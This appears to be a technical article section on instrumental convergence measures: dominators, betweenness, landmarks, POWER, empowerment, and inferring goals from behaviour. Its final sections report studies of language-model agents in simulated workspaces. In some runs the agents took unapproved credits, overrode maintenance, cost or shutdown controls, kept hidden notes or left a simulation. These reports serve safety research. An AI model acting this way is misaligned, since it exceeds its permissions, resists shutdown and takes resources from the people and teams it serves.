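The simplest way to find which states a given state dominates is to delete it and search for everything the agent can still reach. The deleted state dominates every state the search doesn't reach. Without H, an agent in S can reach only S, W and D, so H dominates A, B and C. If engineers add a direct route from S to A, the agent can also reach A without H, so H dominates only B and C.

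Finding every dominator this way takes a separate search for each state, or about m × n steps for n states and m moves. Lengauer and Tarjan (1979), in *A Fast Algorithm for Finding Dominators in a Flowgraph*, gave a much faster method:

1. Explore from the start, following each path as far as possible before backing up, and number the states in order of arrival. The moves that first led to each state form a tree.
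2. For each state w, find its *semidominator*. This is the lowest-numbered state with a path to w on which every state in between has a higher number than w.
3. Check the tree's path from the semidominator down to w, leaving out the semidominator itself. If no state there has a lower-numbered semidominator than w has, w's semidominator is its immediate dominator. Otherwise, w shares its immediate dominator with the state on that path whose semidominator has the lowest number.

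With the direct route from S to A, the search might number the states in the order S, W, H, A, B, C, D. H is both the semidominator and the immediate dominator of B, while A's semidominator is S. Suppose we add a state E that the agent can enter from either A or H, and the search reaches it just after A. E's semidominator is H, but A lies between H and E in the tree and has a lower-numbered semidominator, S, so E's immediate dominator is S. This is correct because the agent can reach E through A without H, or through H without A.

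A simple version of the algorithm takes about m log n steps. For a million states and ten million moves, that is roughly 200 million steps instead of ten trillion, ignoring constant factors. *Finding Dominators in Practice* (Georgiadis, Tarjan and Werneck, 2006) reports that in Lengauer and Tarjan's tests the deletion method was competitive only below about 20 states. It also lists uses for dominators in compilers, circuit testing and the study of extinctions in food webs. *Finding Dominators via Disjoint Set Union* (Fraczak, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2013) describes later algorithms, including one that also outputs evidence that makes its result easy to check.

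### Betweenness and cuts

A dominator has to lie on every path, so a very slow alternative route counts as much as a fast one. *Betweenness centrality* looks only at shortest paths. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, use this version:

betweenness(v) = the sum over all pairs s, t of (σ_st(v) / σ_st) × w_st

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight for the pair. If all weights are equal and every move has the same length, the result depends only on the dynamics. Şimşek and Barto also allow weights that reflect rewards, in which case the result also depends on the goal.

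Another approach is to look for a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of moves whose removal separates a start from a target. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) treats the states these moves lead into as bottlenecks.

The table compares the measures for three versions of the server, with equal weights throughout. It lists the betweenness of H as the average share of shortest paths between other states that pass through H.

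| Version of the server | States H dominates from S | Shortest paths through H | Moves in a minimum cut from S to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B, C | 80% | 1 |
| Direct route from S to A | B, C | 70% | 1 |
| Routes from W to A, B and C | None | 58% | 2 |

In the last version, an agent can do everything from the workspace that it could do with the credential. H no longer dominates anything from S, but it still has the highest betweenness, mainly because agents leaving A or B have to go through it. Betweenness averages over all starting points, including ones the agent may never occupy.

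It can also give a low score to a real dominator. Suppose the original server has one more terminal state, which agents can enter only from W. W dominates that state but lies on only 17 percent of shortest paths, compared with 75 percent for H.

Cuts have a different weakness, which is that they can miss a chokepoint. On the original server, removing either the move from S to H or the move from H to C separates S from C. Menache and colleagues prefer cuts with many states on both sides, which favors the move from S to H. But with the direct route from S to A added, only the move from H to C is a minimum cut. The bottleneck is then C, although every path from S to C still passes through H.

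### Landmarks in planning

Planning programs usually describe a state as a list of facts. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves a given goal. Because many states can share a fact, a goal can have a landmark even when no single state is a dominator. Suppose the server's state also recorded the number of moves so far. Entering H after one move would then lead to a different state than entering it after two, and an agent could continue to A from either. Neither state would dominate A, but "the agent is in H" would still be a landmark for reaching it.

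A landmark can also be a statement that at least one of several facts is true. In the last version of the server in the table, every plan for reaching C makes "the agent is in H or W" true at some point.

Planners also use the order in which landmarks must occur. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) calls an order *necessary* if the first condition is always true immediately before the second becomes true. On the original server, the order from H to A is necessary because the agent can enter A only from H. The order from S to H is weaker, or *greedy-necessary*, because the agent must be in S immediately before it first enters H but can later return to H from A or B.

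Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is as hard as planning itself. The fast algorithms for dominators don't solve this, because they need the whole graph, which is usually far too large to write out. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020), a paper on programs that use landmarks to recognize an agent's goal, notes that most methods therefore look for only some of the landmarks.

Hoffmann and colleagues work backward from the goal. If all the actions that could achieve a fact earliest share a precondition, that precondition becomes a candidate landmark. The method can wrongly propose states that a plan could avoid. In one of their examples, it proposes a town as a landmark because the fastest route to a city passes through it, although the driver could take a slower route through two other towns.

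The method then checks each candidate by deleting every action that makes it true and testing whether the goal is still achievable. To keep the test fast, it assumes that no action ever makes a fact false. This can only make the goal easier to achieve, so if the goal is still impossible, the candidate is certain to be a landmark. In the driver's case, the longer route still works, so the method rejects the town. The assumption can also cause the method to reject real landmarks.

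Hoffmann and colleagues found landmarks, which are things every plan must include, and used them as intermediate goals for existing planners in eight kinds of problem. Two versions of a planner called FF became consistently faster, and another planner, LPG, became faster in about half of the problem types. The resulting plans were usually slightly longer.

### Bottlenecks as subgoals

In the early 2000s, reinforcement learning researchers looked for bottlenecks to speed up learning. An agent that gets a reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. If it first learns how to reach a doorway, it can reuse that skill for every goal on the other side. Researchers call such a skill an *option*, a policy that the agent can follow until it meets a stopping condition, such as arriving at the doorway.

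McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that were common in successful attempts but not in unsuccessful ones. Şimşek and Barto point out that the method works only after the agent has succeeded at least once, and usually many times. It also misses bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the current goal.

Menache and colleagues instead recorded the agent's moves as a graph and computed a minimum cut every 1,000 steps. Their agent started each episode in the left of two rooms and received a reward for reaching a goal in the right one. Its performance, averaged over 50 runs, improved noticeably within two or three episodes, compared with about 25 for the earlier method in the same maze.

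A second maze had two passages between the rooms. The cut included both, even if the agent had mostly used one of them. The agent can reach a goal in the right room through either passage, so neither is necessary by itself, although Turner and colleagues cite this work as finding "convergently instrumental bottleneck states".

Those mazes each had a fixed goal. Şimşek and Barto gave agents 100 tasks, each with a randomly chosen goal state, in each of three environments: two connected rooms, the same rooms with a shortcut between distant states, and a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and other objects. An agent with options for reaching states with higher betweenness than their neighbors learned much faster than one with only the basic moves. Options for reaching random states sometimes helped too, but much less, so extra skills alone don't explain the difference. This makes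 the experiment better evidence that bottlenecks are useful for many goals.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, calls bottlenecks "largely task-agnostic" because they come from the environment's transitions, not its rewards. But most methods for finding them need an explicit graph of the environment, so they work poorly in large or continuous ones. Later *spectral* methods use a mathematical description of how a random walk spreads through the environment. Neural networks can estimate this description without listing every state, and researchers have used these methods to learn options in Atari games and 3D navigation. According to the overview, there is still little theory about how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent get more reward.

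Learning agents can also fail to get through a bottleneck that every successful plan includes. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) tested a game in which four agents have to reach an exit. Each agent can block laser beams of its own color so that the others can pass, but dies if it walks into an unblocked beam of another color. Crossing a beam earns no reward. Two recent methods designed to exploit subgoals did no better than a simpler method that was not. Both completed the task once Molinghen and Lenaerts eliminated the unrewarded crossings.

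In a smaller version of the game, agents learned faster when they got a reward for crossing, and the sooner the reward came, the better their policies were. The bottleneck was the same each time, so its existence didn't determine whether the agents learned to pass it.

### When a chokepoint affects behavior

A chokepoint matters only to an agent whose plans lead to it or beyond it. On the original server, a perfectly patient agent that likes S, W or D best does not need the credential.

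Passing through a chokepoint also doesn't require keeping access to it afterward. With a random goal, such an agent settles in H for only one goal in seven. For three others it continues through H to A, B or C, and would then lose nothing if someone revoked the credential it had used. It would have a reason to keep access if it needed to cross again, for example to update A and B in turn.

A chokepoint also doesn't necessarily give an agent more control. On the server, H gives a perfectly patient agent no more POWER than S or W. But in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), adding walls to a small grid gave the gaps in the walls high *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future states. In the open grid, the center scored highest.

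An agent that needs to pass through a chokepoint again benefits from guarding it only if someone else might close it. Suppose a later passage is worth 1 to the agent, and there is a 20 percent chance that an administrator will first revoke the credential it needs. If guarding the credential reduces that chance to 5 percent, guarding is worth at most 0.15. An agent that could finish its work today might have no reason to guard anything. An agent could also use a chokepoint to trap others, as in the maze, if it benefits from their being stuck.

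This analysis depends on knowing every route, because a single overlooked one can remove a chokepoint, as the direct route from S to A does for goals that need only A. Suppose a security team believes that every path to its database goes through one credential, but there are 100 places where a bypass might exist. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of being open without the team knowing, there is only about a 37 percent chance that the credential is a real chokepoint.

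A graph made from an agent's own history, as in *Q-Cut*, is especially likely to show false chokepoints because it omits every route the agent hasn't tried. Maps of package dependencies or cloud permissions can also omit routes. A map that includes a route nobody can use may instead hide a real chokepoint. One check is to block the supposed chokepoint and see whether agents still get past it. If they don't, there may still be another route that they haven't found.

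## Estimating an agent's options and control in a large environment

Most real environments are too large for a complete table of moves like the server's, so people have to estimate an agent's options from samples or from records of what agents have done.

### Sampling goals to estimate POWER

One can estimate a state's POWER by following the definition. For each of many randomly drawn goals, one finds the best policy and calculates the average future reward the agent would collect from that state. The estimate is the mean of these values across the goals.

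For a perfectly patient agent in S, each goal contributes the highest of seven random rewards. This maximum has a mean of 7/8 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so averaging over a sample of 1,000 goals gives a standard error of about 0.0035.

Estimates for a larger environment don't require sampling more goals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error for 1,000 goals can't exceed 0.016, however many states there are. The hard part is finding the best policy for each goal, because exact methods go through every state many times. In an environment with fifty on/off variables, just storing one random goal would take about nine petabytes at eight bytes per state.

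A program can learn a good policy for each goal instead of calculating the best one. The estimate then tends to be too low, and it depends on how well the program learns, as does the second version of POWER that Turner and colleagues defined. Small errors also matter more in large environments. With independent, uniform rewards, a patient agent has a POWER of 0.999 if it can choose among a thousand states and 0.999999 if it can choose among a million, so a learning error of 0.001 is enough to hide the difference.

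### POWER in a maze

Before their experiments with two agents, Harris and Suo mapped POWER for a single agent in grids small enough to solve exactly. The agent could stay in its cell or move to a neighboring one. On a three-by-three grid, the center had the most POWER. We can check this for a fully impatient agent, whose POWER is 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 at the middle of an edge and 5/6 in the center.

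In a larger maze, the cells with the most POWER depended on the agent's patience. With a discount factor of 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, where it was about equal, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris and Suo compared two junctions that offered the same number of moves. The agent needed at least ten steps to reach the far corner from the first, but could reach any cell within seven steps from the second. Only the patient agent had noticeably more POWER at the second junction. They found the same shift in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

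Harris and Suo thought this concentration hinted at competition, since several far-sighted agents might want the same few places. But their maps compare cells only with others at the same discount factor, which can make small differences look important. Because the central junction is at most seven steps from any cell, the bound for reversible moves implies that no cell's POWER can be more than 0.07 below the junction's at a discount factor of 0.99. For a fully impatient agent, the gap between a dead end and a junction of three corridors is 0.13. So as agents become more patient, fewer places have the highest POWER, but being elsewhere lowers POWER by less.

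Gladstone AI, the company where Harris and Suo did this work, has released its software, POWERplay, so that other researchers can run similar experiments.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure that doesn't require any goals. They treat the environment as a communication channel that carries information from an agent's actions to its own sensors:

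empowerment over n steps = the maximum of I(n actions; sensor reading after n steps)

Here I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that the sensor reading provides about the actions. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including at random. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. An agent with a hundred actions that all have the same visible result has no empowerment.

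If every move has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can be in after n steps. The table gives empowerment in bits for the server, assuming the agent can tell all seven states apart.

| State | One step | Two steps | Three or more steps | POWER, perfectly patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.00 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 7/8 |
| W | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.81 | 7/8 |
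| H | 2.32 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 7/8 |
| A or B | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 7/8 |
| C or D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent has more one-step empowerment in H than in S, although a patient agent has the same POWER in both. The difference in empowerment comes from the horizon and disappears at two steps.

Empowerment measures how well an agent can select outcomes, while POWER measures how much reward it can expect. Suppose an agent has two actions, each intended to reach a different state. Each action reaches its intended state 90 percent of the time and the other state the rest of the time. Compared with reliable actions, this cuts the agent's one-step empowerment nearly in half, from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Its POWER, looking one step ahead, falls from 0.667 to 0.633. An agent with no influence has a POWER of 0.5, so the unreliable agent keeps 80 percent of the advantage that reliable actions would give it.

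Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment for MDPs, partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon. Empowerment may never converge as the horizon grows. For example, suppose an agent must move at every step, either from a hall to one of four rooms or from a room back to the hall. Starting in the hall, it has 2 bits of empowerment if the horizon is an odd number of steps and none if it is even, because an even number of steps always returns it to the hall.

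They also object that empowerment ignores control over the states an agent passes through. They suggest measuring information about the whole path instead, which *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does for a person working with a robot. On the server, an agent in S can follow 33 different paths in three moves, which gives 5.04 bits, compared with 2.81 bits for the final state alone.

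*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead starts from a person's ability to attain each of many goals. It proposes that adding an unreachable goal should not change the person's power, and that being reliable at some goals should count for more than being mediocre at all of them. These rules lead to a formula that raises each ability to an exponent greater than 1 before adding them. Suppose one person can attain two goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and another can attain each with a probability of 0.6. A plain average rates them equally, but with an exponent of 2, the first person's total is 0.90 and the second's is 0.72.

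### What the sensors leave out

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate empowerment with an agent on an endless grid. The agent can reach any of 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box slightly lowers the empowerment of a nearby agent by blocking some routes. A pushable box raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent's sensors don't register the pushable box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can still push the box. An estimate can therefore completely miss a kind of control if the description leaves out what the agent controls.

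They also mapped a maze of a hundred cells. Over ten steps, empowerment was generally highest in cells with a short average distance to the others, much like POWER for Harris and Suo's patient agent. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves more generally that, in environments with finitely many states, states with high empowerment are central among the patterns of future visits that the agent can produce, and that an agent can adapt from them to later tasks. The result about adapting doesn't hold in general when states vary continuously.

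### Effective empowerment

Channel capacity describes what an agent could do regardless of its goals, while *effective* empowerment describes how much its actual choices affect what happens later. *Active Inference* (2026) illustrates a similar distinction with a footballer who could send the ball in many directions but, in front of an open goal, will almost certainly shoot. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) explains that channel capacity assigns a value to a state, while effective empowerment assigns one to a set of policies from that state.

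The table shows how many bits an agent's first move from S reveals about its later state on the server, assuming that agents with goals take the shortest route.

| Agent | State after one move | State after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| Perfectly patient, with a new random goal each time | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Perfectly patient, always with the same goal | 0 | 0 |

All three agents face the same environment. The random agent scores highest after one move, but its next move partly cancels the effect of the first. The agent with a fixed goal scores zero because its first move is always the same, so observing the move adds no information. Effective empowerment therefore depends on the skill and variety of an agent's behavior, as well as on the options its environment provides.

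### Estimating it from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a method for agents in which a language model chooses actions by writing text. Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well for these agents, because two different sentences can describe the same state. A counting program would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places.

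EELMA first converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. It then trains neural networks to distinguish the observation that came later in the same run from observations in unrelated runs. One score uses only the current observation, and another also uses the agent's action. If the action makes the later observation much easier to recognize, the action had a large effect. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many steps, estimates effective empowerment.

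Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate the true values directly. The rank correlations between the estimated and calculated values for individual states were between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the observations, EELMA's typical error in the grid was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting. EELMA was less reliable for the puzzle. In one comparison with reworded observations, its average estimate was 0.025 bits, while the true figure was 0.295.

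In the grid experiments, effective empowerment depended on the environment. An agent shut in by fixed boxes could only move back and forth between two squares and had very little effective empowerment. An agent with an open route had more, and one that could move the boxes had the most. Other tests kept the rules the same and changed the agent. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

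Song and colleagues then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They compared effective empowerment with task success, giving more credit for quicker successes. In three of the four kinds of website, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, an online shop, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few cases. Simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visited, did worse.

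The exceptions show that an agent can score high without being useful. In about 40 percent of its runs on a copy of Reddit, one model left the simulation for outside websites, usually the real Reddit. This raised its score but didn't help with its tasks. In a customer service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and got many different error messages. EELMA counted this variety as influence, so the smaller models scored higher than the larger one.

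EELMA can also rate individual actions. In one version of an online shop's administration site, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score is an approximation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries.

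Logging in resembles taking the credential on the server, since both let the agent reach new states. EELMA detected this effect without anyone labeling the login as important. GPT-4o-mini never logged in on the same site, so a search limited to its runs would have missed this route. A low score may mean that the environment offers little control or that the agent hasn't found it.

### Dividing the state into parts

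All these measures can be applied to a model that treats the world as a single, undivided state. John Wentworth objected to modeling the world this way in a review of Turner's post about POWER. If any change produces an entirely new state, the model has no simple way to represent an agent controlling one part of the world, changing only a small part, or competing with another agent for a particular resource.

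Wentworth's example is a strategy game in which players build and destroy units and buildings. These can be arranged on the map in an enormous number of ways, but over a long game what matters is mainly how many resources each player has. More generally, he argued that distant parts of the world often depend on only a few nearby variables, so agents that want to influence distant things will compete for control of those variables. He thought this feature of the world determines whether instrumental convergence occurs. Turner largely agreed, but noted that some agents may care about neither the distant things nor the variables that control them. He also liked a definition of POWER that doesn't depend on how someone divides up the state.

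A *factored* model makes these dependencies explicit by giving each variable its own rule. Wentworth suggested a network of variables, some of which the agent sets by its decisions. Suppose an environment has fifty on/off variables, and the next value of each depends on the agent's action and three of the variables. Then, for each action, fifty tables of eight rows each replace the full list of states. The model also shows whether many of the variables depend on the same budget or credential. Finding the best plan may still be very hard.

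### A measurement procedure

The following procedure uses these methods to examine the four properties in an environment too large to list completely:

1. Fix the boundary, the actor and the horizon. Decide whether the agent's memory, copies of it and people who might help it belong to the agent or to the environment. Specify which permissions the agent has and how many steps or hours to consider.
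2. List the actions, including indirect ones such as asking an administrator for access or editing a script that another program will run. Group commands that have the same effect.
3. Test the transitions in a safe copy of the environment. Take each action from several different states, record what happens, and try to get back. If 300 attempts to return all succeed, the failure rate could still be about 1 percent.
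4. Compute the four properties. Count the distinct states within the horizon, or estimate empowerment if the results of actions are uncertain. Measure the probability, time and cost of undoing each action. Repeat the count with and without each resource. Finally, remove each suspected chokepoint and search again for routes around it.
5. Change the description and repeat the calculations. Merge states that may not differ in any important way, split others, and try a shorter and a longer horizon.

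The last step can reverse a result. One step ahead, H has more empowerment than S on the server, but if an auditor merges A, B and C into one state, H's empowerment falls to 1.58 bits while S's stays at 2. Adding detail can remove differences between states. A commenter on the theorems argued that including a log of all the agent's actions in the state gives every state equally many possible successors. If the log also records commands that do nothing, and each version of the log has an independent random reward, then even D has as much POWER as H.

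## Telling the environment's influence from the goal's

Suppose an auditor sees an agent in the server example take the deployment credential and wants to infer its goal. The auditor assumes that the agent is perfectly patient, has a random goal and takes the shortest route to the state it likes best. Before the agent moves, each of the seven states is equally likely to be its favorite. After it moves to H, the favorite could still be H, A, B or C. If it had moved to D instead, the auditor would know the favorite.

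An observation with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information. The move to H has a probability of 4/7, so it carries 0.8 bits. A move to D carries 2.8 bits, which is the amount needed to identify one state out of seven. An auditor who worries that the agent wants to delete the database should raise that probability from 1/7 to 1/4 after seeing it take the credential. But the probability that it wants to run service A rises by just as much. Every path to A, B or C goes through H, so the move doesn't show which of the three the agent is heading for. If the credential led to 20 destinations instead of three, taking it would carry only 0.2 bits.

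The move is also evidence about whether the agent is pursuing a goal at all. An agent that moves at random takes the credential one time in four, and a patient agent with a random goal is 2.3 times as likely to take it. The agent that moves at random is 1.75 times as likely as the patient agent to shut down at once.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one, because a reward function that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal.

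Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave behavior the same when rewards are attached to moves instead of states. One such change, *potential shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in A, and let Φ be 5 for H and 0 for every other state. The agent gets an extra 4.5 for taking the credential, but loses 5 when it moves on to A one step later. That loss is discounted to 4.5, so it cancels the gain. If the agent stays in H forever instead, it loses 0.5 at every step, which also adds up to 4.5 after discounting.

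One of these reward functions includes a large bonus for taking the credential and the other includes none, yet both make the same policies optimal on this server and on any other. Watching such an agent therefore can't show whether it values the credential for its own sake, but predicting what it will do doesn't require knowing that.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than an optimal one. An optimal policy shows only which moves are best in each state. Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that make a mistake less often the more reward they would lose by it, so the frequency of each mistake shows the size of the loss. Such a policy determines the reward function except for potential shaping and, when a move has several possible outcomes, how its reward is divided among them.

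That last exception matters when the environment changes. Suppose a restart command is equally likely to lead to A or B. An agent that gets 1 when the command leads to A and 0 when it leads to B will use the command just as often as an agent with these two rewards reversed. If engineers then change the command so that it always leads to B, the first agent gets 0 from using it and the second gets 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits the behavior in one can give that action any average reward in the other. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads.

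They suggest reducing the ambiguity by combining behavior from several environments. On the server, if a patient agent settles in A, we learn that A is its favorite state but not how it ranks the other six. If engineers close A, the agent will settle in its second choice. There are 5,040 possible rankings, so learning the whole ranking takes 12.3 bits, while watching the agent on one version of the server gives at most 2.8.

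### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly behavior suggests that a system is pursuing some goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict it. Their measure works as follows:

1. Propose a goal. For each level of success that an agent could have at it, find the most random policy that reaches that level.
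2. Choose the one of these policies that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract how well one could predict the system by assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, then moves left or right. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.28 bits for the goal of getting cheese. If it always goes toward the cheese, it scores 1 bit, and if it moves at random, it scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because that behavior is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

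The environment affects this score. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and scored an optimal agent at each size. The agent's score for reaching the target fell as the task became easier, because chance could explain more of its success. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal described that behavior well.

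The measure doesn't separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. An agent that always moves from S to H scores 2 bits, the maximum for that choice, whether the proposed goal is to reach A or to hold the credential.

The score also depends on the choice of variables. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly that, so scoring a language model on its own text would be uninformative. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the environment, not just watching the system.

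### Varying one thing at a time

Researchers can learn more from experiments than from observation alone, because they can change the goal, the environment or the agent while keeping the other two fixed. The table shows each comparison on the server, for agents that take the shortest route.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent's favorite state is D instead of A | It shuts down instead of taking the credential |
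| Environment | Engineers add a direct route from S to A, the agent's favorite | It goes straight to A instead of taking the credential |
| Agent | The discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.9, with rewards of 0.9 for D, 0.95 for A and 0.1 elsewhere | It shuts down instead of taking the credential |

The environment's share of the explanation depends on which environments, goals and agents people compare. For example, adding the direct route to A changes a patient agent's first move for one goal in seven, while removing the credential changes it for four in seven.

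With language models, the goal is also harder to hold fixed. Researchers can give two models the same instructions, but training may have given them different preferences as well as different skills. Comparing the models therefore doesn't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the agent. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that many motives could lead a model to the same action. *Model Incrimination* (2026) gives confusion as an example of a harmless cause of an action that looks alarming.

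### Shortcuts in seven work tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) systematically varied the environment and the model in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten language models seven tasks in simulated workspaces with files, tools and written policies. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a token ledger through an audit | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve |
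| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use an account with higher priority that belongs to someone else |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Disable the cost controls |
| Submit analyses before a virtual machine closes down | Interfere with the shutdown controls |
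| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

Some of these are standard examples of instrumental convergence, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, and others are related shortcuts. The prompts didn't mention the shortcuts, so the models had to find them in the workspace.

Every task had eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the workspace to see whether the model had used the shortcut. After two corrections by hand, the count of runs that used it was 86, or 5.1 percent. The table breaks down that count by version, using the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

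| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official path open | 4 |
| Someone is watching | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Success described as critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official path blocked | 37 |

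Blocking the official path had by far the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the model that success was critical had no effect. So what the model could do in the workspace mattered more than how urgently the prompt described the task. Even with the official path blocked, models used the shortcut in fewer than one run in five and usually left the task unfinished.

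The contrast between the useful and the useless shortcut is the best evidence about motive. Both versions permitted the shortcut, but models used it in 17 runs when it helped with the task and in only one when it didn't. If they had used it out of curiosity or because they misunderstood the rules, its usefulness should have mattered much less. Using a permitted shortcut isn't evidence of disobedience, though, and excluding both versions leaves 68 cases in 1,260 runs, or 5.4 percent.

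The models differed about as much as the versions did. Gemini 3 Flash used the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent. Together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2 percent, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never used the shortcut. Each model had only 21 runs in the blocked version, so a model that never used the shortcut there could still have a true rate of up to about 13 percent.

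In two runs of the budget task, one with GLM-5.1 and one with GPT-5.5, the official path was blocked, and both models were 500 credits short after trying the approved steps. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. The environment and instructions were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from chance.

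The environment strongly affects how often models take shortcuts, but models in the same environment also behave very differently from one another. The two effects depend on each other, since blocking the path made a large difference for some models and no visible difference for two. The tasks mattered too, since three of the seven produced 73 of the 86 cases.

Three language models, one of them also among the ten tested, helped audit the 86 cases. In 83 of them, the audit supported the view that the model had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official path first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the relevant limits. In two of the other three cases, the model seems to have only read a file, and the scoring program wrongly counted this as an attempt to change it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent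 planning against users' interests.

They also tested the two Gemini models again on the three tasks with the most cases. With the official path blocked, the models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they had an approved way to report the obstacle, they used the shortcut in four of 18 runs, and 14 runs ended with an accepted report. A simple reminder of the policy also reduced the number to four, but mostly through its effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from seven of nine runs to none, while Gemini 3 Flash went from six to four.

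### Twelve factors in eleven environments

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, used a larger sample to examine which features of an environment matter. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments, where a model could, for example, suppress a message that recommended discontinuing it. In each environment, they randomly varied as many of 12 factors as possible.

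They called six of these factors *strategic* because each affects whether an unapproved action would serve some goal. Examples are a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, a threat to replace the model, and whether the action would work. The six *non-strategic* factors include the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions about how independently to act.

The two groups of factors explained about equal amounts of the variation in behavior. For most models, the strategic factors' share was between 30 and 70 percent, and it didn't clearly rise or fall with the models' capabilities. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether half is a lot. Deciding which factors belong in which group also takes judgment, and a different list of factors would give a different share.

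*Instrumental Choices* measured each factor's effect by how much it multiplied the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By this measure, a rise from 1 to 2 percent is about equal to a rise from 33 to 50 percent. Blocking the official path multiplied the odds of a shortcut by 11.

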